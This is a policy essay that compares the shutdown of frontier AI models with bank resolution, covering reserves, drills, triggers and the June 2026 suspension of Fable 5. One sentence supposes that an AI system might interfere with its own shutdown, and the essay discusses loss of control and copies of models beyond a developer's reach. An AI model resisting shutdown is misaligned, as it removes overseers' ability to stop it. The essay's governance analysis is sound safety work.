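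Customers also have to prepare to use a rival by opening an account, signing a contract and testing their instructions on the rival's model. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* recommends that companies pay for minimum backup options now. Forrester also warns against depending on a single supplier, but points out that a European or Chinese model would bring its own risk of export controls.

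### Should the law regulate models or developers?

Ring-fencing protects a retail bank from losses elsewhere in its group. It would do less against a faulty model, because two subsidiaries that run the same model have the same fault, even if they are legally separate. Structural requirements would therefore have to serve other purposes, such as keeping a fallback running or ensuring that someone could still stop a model if its developer went bankrupt.

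The closest existing proposal is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor. They argue that laws on the most advanced AI should mainly cover large developers, rather than particular models or uses. Under their sample wording, a law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one.

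They compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and the safety of an AI service likewise depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. They also warn that one faulty model could affect others if the developer used it to update them or to monitor the developer's own security. Even an earlier model may then be an unreliable fallback.

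Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules based on a model's training would soon be out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding. It almost certainly used too little computing power in training to have been covered by SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

Regulating the developer would also avoid some arguments about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could define the boundaries between its models as it liked, as long as an up-to-date document described how each public model should behave. Shutdown plans could work the same way, although Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose this. A plan would have to cover every model, including any version adapted for one customer. A shutdown order would still have to state exactly which versions must stop, so the definition of a model would still matter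 in an emergency.

A spending threshold is also a poor guide to how much society depends on a company, because a developer could spend $2 billion on a model that few people use. The EU's AI Act includes a more direct measure, presuming a market impact when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). But losing a model may do more harm at ten hospitals than at 10,000 advertising agencies, so an authority would still need to know what customers use it for.

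### A unit for critical customers, and one that can say stop

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possible duties ranging from disclosure to intensive inspection like that of nuclear plants, but they don't recommend any of them. They also don't propose reorganising developers. The bank rules suggest two ways that reorganisation might help with a shutdown.

A developer could move its critical customers into a service company separate from research and training. The company would hold the customers' contracts, keep the register, employ the necessary engineers and control the chips reserved for the earlier model. An authority could then halt the developer's research or withdraw its newest model while the service company kept the earlier model running as a fallback. Barclays has a similar service company, which provides technology to several parts of the bank.

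Separation could be expensive. It accounts for a little over 2% of British ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses, but the proportion might be higher for an AI developer. Developers can move chips between customers and research as demand changes, and a strict separation would leave some chips idle.

A developer could also go bankrupt. The people who take charge of it must then act for its creditors, and the model's weights may be its most valuable asset. They would have reason to keep a questionable model earning money or to sell it to the highest bidder, and the staff who monitored it might leave. A separate unit could hold the weights, have the legal authority to stop the model, and keep enough money and staff to survive the developer's bankruptcy.

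Such a unit would have to exist well before the developer got into trouble. Creditors who had lent against the weights would probably challenge a last-minute transfer, much as a US bank's creditors might challenge money that the parent sent to its subsidiaries just before bankruptcy. If the unit had to run the model as well as store it, it would also need the necessary software and engineers. Every additional copy of the weights also gives thieves another target.

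Who has the authority to shut down an AI system matters even in a healthy company, because the managers who would decide also answer for the lost revenue. A regulator could instead control the shutdown switch, and the developer could sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The company could then no longer delay a shutdown to protect its revenue, but a regulator facing a large claim might also hesitate.

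Splitting developers into more companies would also give them more ways to avoid the rules. For example, a developer that spends $1.2 billion a year could divide that spending between a research company with $700 million and a service company with $500 million, and neither would reach Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have methods for treating related companies as one, including banking's tests of common control. They also expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. A law that required developers to split up would have to apply a common-control test from the start.

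### Paying for a shutdown

A developer that has to stop a dangerous model may well be solvent, so it needs cash more than bail-in debt. It must still pay its staff, rent its chips and store the weights securely while it investigates the fault, and it may owe customers refunds.

Suppose a developer normally earns $100 million a month and has monthly costs of $60 million that do not fall during a shutdown. If the fallback brings in $25 million a month, the developer is short by $35 million a month, or $105 million over three months. Without a fallback to sell, it would need $180 million over the same period.

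A reserve could cover this. British banks' service companies must hold at least a sixth of their annual fixed costs in reserve. The same share here would be $120 million, enough for two months without any revenue or more than three with the fallback. Applying the banking rule to AI is an inference, and it is uncertain how long the reserve should last. Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days, but a serious fault in a model's training could take much longer to fix.

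The reserve would let the developer afford a shutdown but would not make it want one. In the example, a shutdown turns a monthly profit of $40 million into a loss of $35 million, leaving the developer $75 million a month worse off than if it kept operating, or $225 million over three months. The reserve does not reduce this cost, because the money already belongs to the developer.

Mengesha's proposal aims to change this incentive. Companies could post bonds or take out insurance, and would forfeit the money if they failed to act when one of their declared triggers occurred. Companies with good plans could also earn rewards, such as lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. In the example, a $50 million bond would not change the decision by itself. The bond would need to exceed $225 million, unless fines, lawsuits or concern about the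 harm already gave the developer enough reason to stop.

Another problem with bonds is that the company writes its own triggers, and could make them vague or set them so high that they are never met. To address this, Mengesha proposes that an independent technical panel choose the scenarios and the standard for auditing plans. He also explains that companies are unlikely to prepare enough on their own, because the benefits of spare capacity spread across society, while the company that keeps it ready pays the whole cost and may fall behind competitors that do not.

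Developers could instead pay into a shared fund that would compensate any of them for a justified shutdown. This would reduce the cost of stopping, but careful companies might pay for careless ones. The fund could charge more to members that were poorly prepared, as deposit insurers charge more to riskier banks.

The rules for closing US nuclear plants are a partial precedent. Owners must show, while a plant is running, that money will be available to dismantle it later. The fund grows while the business still has customers, as an AI reserve would have to. But every nuclear plant closes eventually, and engineers can estimate the cost of dismantling it. An AI shutdown may never happen, or it may happen before the model has earned much money. A reserve that built up slowly over a model's life would be smallest just after release, when some faults are most likely to appear.

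Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for radiation damage to the insurance available to it. This helps victims receive money quickly, but leaves any damage above the limit uncovered. They argue that similar limits could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety standards. For shutdowns, a legislator could limit customers' claims for lost service if the developer had tested its fallbacks and shut the system down in good faith. The developer would have less reason to delay a shutdown, but customers would bear more of their own losses.

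### What would a shutdown assessment ask?

An assessment would need someone with the right to inspect developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes government examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. They would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework met federal standards. Each framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment.

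ARI also proposes an emergency power to recall a released model that has caused severe harm or risks doing so, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would require a covered incident to have occurred already. ARI's recall order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under ARI's plan, every framework would have to address five risk areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control. These cover the dangers of the model but not the disruption from withdrawing it, which examiners would need an additional mandate to assess.

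The FSB asks whether a bank's resolution is both feasible and credible. For AI, the corresponding questions would be whether the developer can stop the model and whether the effects would be tolerable if it did. The evidence might look like this:

| Question | Evidence that would count towards a pass |
|---|---|
| Does the developer know its critical users? | Officials contact a sample of customers, including some who buy through another company, and the register matches their answers |
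| Can it stop every copy of the model that it controls? | In an unannounced drill, requests to the chosen copies stop within the time limit, and outside inspectors find none still running |
| Do the fallbacks work? | Critical customers use them for real work for a day, and errors and delays stay within agreed limits |
| Could a fallback have the same fault? | Outside testers try the same attack on the fallback and report what happens |
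| Is there enough capacity for everyone? | Officials add up the plans of all developers and customers, and no spare chip appears twice |
| Can the developer pay its bills? | The cash is available at once, and the developer can recalculate its needs within a day when officials change the scenario |
| Who decides to stop and to restart? | Named staff make both decisions in a rehearsal with the chief executive absent, using criteria written beforehand |

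A written plan would not be enough for any of these, as the tests of Citigroup's derivatives showed. Examiners should therefore run drills, choosing the fault and the date themselves and telling the developer as late as is safe. They could test a small part of the service at a time to avoid cutting off a real hospital, which is the kind of harm the drills are meant to prevent.

They would also need to vary the length of the shutdown. A pharmacist may manage without the software for 72 hours but not for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. A permanent withdrawal would require a replacement rather than a temporary workaround.

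A separate result for each scenario would be more informative than a single grade. The developer with 10,000 chips could pass a scenario in which only its newest model was faulty if 750 chips were ready and critical customers had successfully worked with the earlier model. If both models were faulty, the developer should fail unless its rivals had agreed to take critical requests first and had shown in a joint exercise that they could recognise those requests.

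## What could prevent an AI shutdown even after preparation?

A dangerous model might keep running even if its developer had passed every test in a shutdown assessment. Officials might disagree about whether the danger justified a shutdown, or be afraid to order one. Copies of the model might be running on computers outside the developer's control. The most serious obstacles in 2026 are the lack of an agreed trigger for a shutdown and the weakness of the authorities, though lawmakers could do a lot about both.

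### When should an authority act?

Bank resolution can start before a bank runs out of money. British and EU law allow it when a bank is "failing or likely to fail", which includes when it will soon be unable to pay its debts. Officials still need judgement, as FINMA did with Credit Suisse, but they are judging cash, assets and debts, which banks have long measured.

AI has no comparable test, and existing laws, bills and policies use very different triggers:

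| Instrument | What allows or prompts action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident that has already occurred | It may come too late |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Experts have no agreed way to measure one |
| Developers' safety policies | A model reaches a capability named in advance | The developer usually sets the threshold and runs the tests |
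| Commerce Department order of June 2026 | No published standard | Outsiders cannot check whether the facts justified it |

Waiting for an incident avoids arguments about predictions, but a model could do most of its damage before anyone reported the incident. Faster reporting would help somewhat. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists deadlines much shorter than the federal bill's 15 days. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

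Zhang and colleagues would rather act before an incident, by having developers test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and commit in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold. A Chinese framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI does this with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release. These thresholds come early enough, but they are better at justifying tighter access than a shutdown, because dangerous capabilities can also have good uses. A model that can find security flaws in software, for example, is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

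Experts also have no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyber or biological attacks, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which analyzes a legislative proposal by OpenAI. The proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. Khan expects "critical safety incident" to be hard to define too, because the US government still has no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them.

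The June order against Anthropic shows that when officials act early without a standard, their grounds can be disputed and poorly explained. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes two incompatible accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order either.

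Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a graded response instead:

1. For a narrow bypass, the developer fixes the fault and monitors the model.
2. If the model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer restricts access and keeps more detailed logs.
3. If a model has a high-risk capability and its safeguards can fail, an authority imposes temporary restrictions until the developer improves them.
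4. For an acute threat to national security, the authority can issue an emergency order.

In an emergency, the authority would spend up to 72 hours checking the claim, then impose a temporary measure. It would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the authority missed its deadlines. Rasser accepts that nobody could evaluate a whole model in 72 hours, but an authority that had tested the model before release would only have to check one specific claim.

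This is a good answer to most of the trigger problem. A short restriction can rest on weaker evidence than a permanent withdrawal, because a mistake does less harm. But 72 hours is too long if a model is causing damage by the minute, so the developer would still need its own rules for stopping the model immediately.

### Would officials use the power?

Jeffery Zhang's argument that bank officials are too afraid to use untested methods could also apply to AI. A government might hesitate to switch off a service that millions of people use at work, even if the developer had prepared for a shutdown.

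The US government's order on Fable 5 in June does not show that officials would withdraw a model that hospitals had relied on for two years. The government acted quickly, after what Rasser describes as a 24-hour scramble, even though Anthropic said the model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But Fable 5 was only three days old, and customers could return to earlier models. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. Rozenshtein reports that the administration had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, although the broadcaster DW says the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

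The best reply is that preparation makes a shutdown less costly. Suppose a faulty model might cause $20 billion of harm, all of which a shutdown would prevent. If the shutdown would cost users $2 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 10%. If tested fallbacks cut that cost to $200 million, the threshold falls to 1%. Officials could therefore act earlier and on weaker evidence.

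If the shutdown would prevent only half the harm, perhaps because attackers could switch to another model, the two thresholds would double to 20% and 2%. Officials may also give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they prevent, because an outage is easier to notice than an attack that did not happen. Preparation makes the outage smaller but does not remove this bias.

AI officials have two advantages over bank authorities. First, a developer can switch off a model for a few customers for an hour as a drill, whereas no authority can convert a healthy bank's bonds into shares for practice. Regular drills would give officials experience before an emergency. Second, a model can return to service after a mistaken shutdown, although some damage may last. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, told a court in June that losing access was eroding its viability, according to Rasser.

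Drills and fallbacks will not persuade a government that doubts the danger. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports. But in a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. People who support a pause may still oppose a shutdown that takes away a service they use every day.

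Preparation therefore helps a great deal when officials fear the disruption, and the Swiss authorities' choice in 2023 suggests that such fear matters. It helps much less if officials do not believe the warning, or if they want to protect the industry.

### Copies outside the developer's control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A foreign company can also offer its own model from computers abroad.

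The AI Kill Switch Act partly reflects these limits, because it covers companies that offer AI through a hosted or similar service. The U.S. House text would require officials updating the definitions to consider how developers make their weights available. This could bring more companies under the law, but it would not give anyone control over copies already in circulation. A system might also interfere with its own shutdown, so the means of stopping it should not depend on its cooperation.

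Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to put the control in AI chips, which would need a valid operating licence to run. Such chips could stop even a stolen model. But the licence would not affect older chips without the mechanism, and whoever issued the licences would gain power over far more than one model.

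Customers can install controls too. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single AI agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agents need. A hospital with such a control would not have to wait for the developer to act.

National borders also complicate a shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that US export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading. Rasser adds that sudden interruptions may push customers towards cheaper Chinese models, which an American shutdown order would not reach. The June order also cut off customers in countries that had no say in it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, writes that the order angered Europeans. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that Europeans should not treat it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. Even an order not aimed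 at Europeans can stop a European hospital's software, so foreign regulators would need to know about it and have their own fallbacks ready.

A shutdown requirement is still useful despite these limits, though they reduce what it can achieve. It should cover the copies that the developer runs itself and those that cloud companies run for it under contract. A company that runs published weights on its own computers would keep its service if the developer shut down, so it has less need of a fallback. For published weights, a requirement is useful only if it is imposed before release, when an authority could ask whether anyone might need to stop the model later.

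### What can AI authorities do in 2026?

The main US body for testing advanced AI is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had roughly 30 staff in July, according to Rasser, far fewer than JPMorgan Chase alone once had working on its living will.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. It has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research.

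The centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. La Nación reports that some people think this could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings. The critics' concern matters more for shutdown assessments, because customers need to trust both good and bad results.

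The centre has some useful experience. Rasser counts more than 40 evaluations and agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But a White House order in June ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, so the government used export law against Anthropic ten days later.

Courts may not uphold that power. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that giving someone access to a hosted model counts as an export, because the model itself stays on the developer's computers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

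Funding would be the easiest part to fix. Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Hiring may be slower. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a different agency in the Department of Homeland Security would write the shutdown rules, and it would need its own experts.

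OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends building up the centre before giving it new duties. The centre would then evaluate the most capable models before release, but could not block their release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the evaluation requirement would therefore be only as effective as the centre's capacity allowed.

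A similar rule for shutdown assessments would let a developer pass if officials were too busy to finish its assessment. A safer rule would let the developer keep its existing critical customers but take on no new ones until the assessment was finished. This would resemble the growth limits on Wells Fargo and protect current users from delays by officials.

Bank authorities have permanent teams at the largest banks and long experience with failures, yet the FDIC's inspector general found the agency poorly prepared for large regional banks to fail. AI officials have little more than the June suspension to learn from, and they could not run a full programme of surprise drills today.

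However, assessing whether a model can be shut down requires less new science than assessing whether it might escape control. Inspectors can see whether requests stop and whether a hospital's fallback works. Khan counts only about five frontier developers. Hospital and bank regulators could check critical customers. Officials could start with a few uses, such as payments and emergency care, and expand as they hired more people.

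### Smaller developers and false confidence

A requirement costs small companies proportionally more if part of its cost is fixed. Khan warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for startups entering the top tier of AI development. For example, if a register and yearly drills cost $5 million for any developer, they would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.05% from one earning $10 billion. The cost of reserved chips is less of a barrier because it depends on how many critical requests a developer handles.

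The AI Kill Switch Act exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and officials would have to consider the burden on small businesses when they update its definitions. A shutdown requirement could also tie a developer's duties to the critical uses of its system. A small developer serving ten hospitals would then have to prepare for a shutdown's effects on those hospitals, while a developer whose system only wrote advertisements would have little to do.

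Certification could still make the market more concentrated. If only three developers had services certified as safe to stop, hospitals and banks might all move to them. A fault shared by two of the three would then affect more critical users and leave fewer rivals to take over. Customers might also reduce their own backup staff because an authority had approved the supplier.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to meet the government's minimum and do no more, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". Banking offers some support for this concern. The Bank of England lowered its capital benchmark partly because it trusted resolution arrangements that no large UK bank has yet had to use.

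An authority could reduce the false confidence by dating its results and withdrawing a pass if critical customers could no longer operate their fallbacks. It would also have to track how many of them depended on the same model. These steps would not remove the problem, but customers already rely heavily on AI services without any such checks.

### Could a government misuse a shutdown power?

The June order gives reason for concern that a shutdown power could be misused. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models were used. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated when the Commerce Department acted in June. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his case for reform does not depend on that suspicion. Reason quotes Thierer's view that a federal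 shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create unforeseen problems than to stop an attack in time.

But the government stopped two models without a law written for that purpose. Without one, officials could try export controls again unless a court prevented them. A specific law could set limits. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, includes an appeal process and would require officials to explain each order to Congress. Rasser would also require independent validation and strict time limits. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

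An order should also let the people needed to fix the fault keep working on it. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. Rozenshtein warns that even a narrower control on model weights could exclude researchers the company needs to fix the problem.

Preparation makes this risk worse in one respect, because it makes unjustified shutdowns less disruptive, as well as justified ones. If fallbacks work well, most customers may barely notice that a model has gone, and the developer may be the only one left to object. An independent review should therefore be automatic rather than depend on customer complaints.
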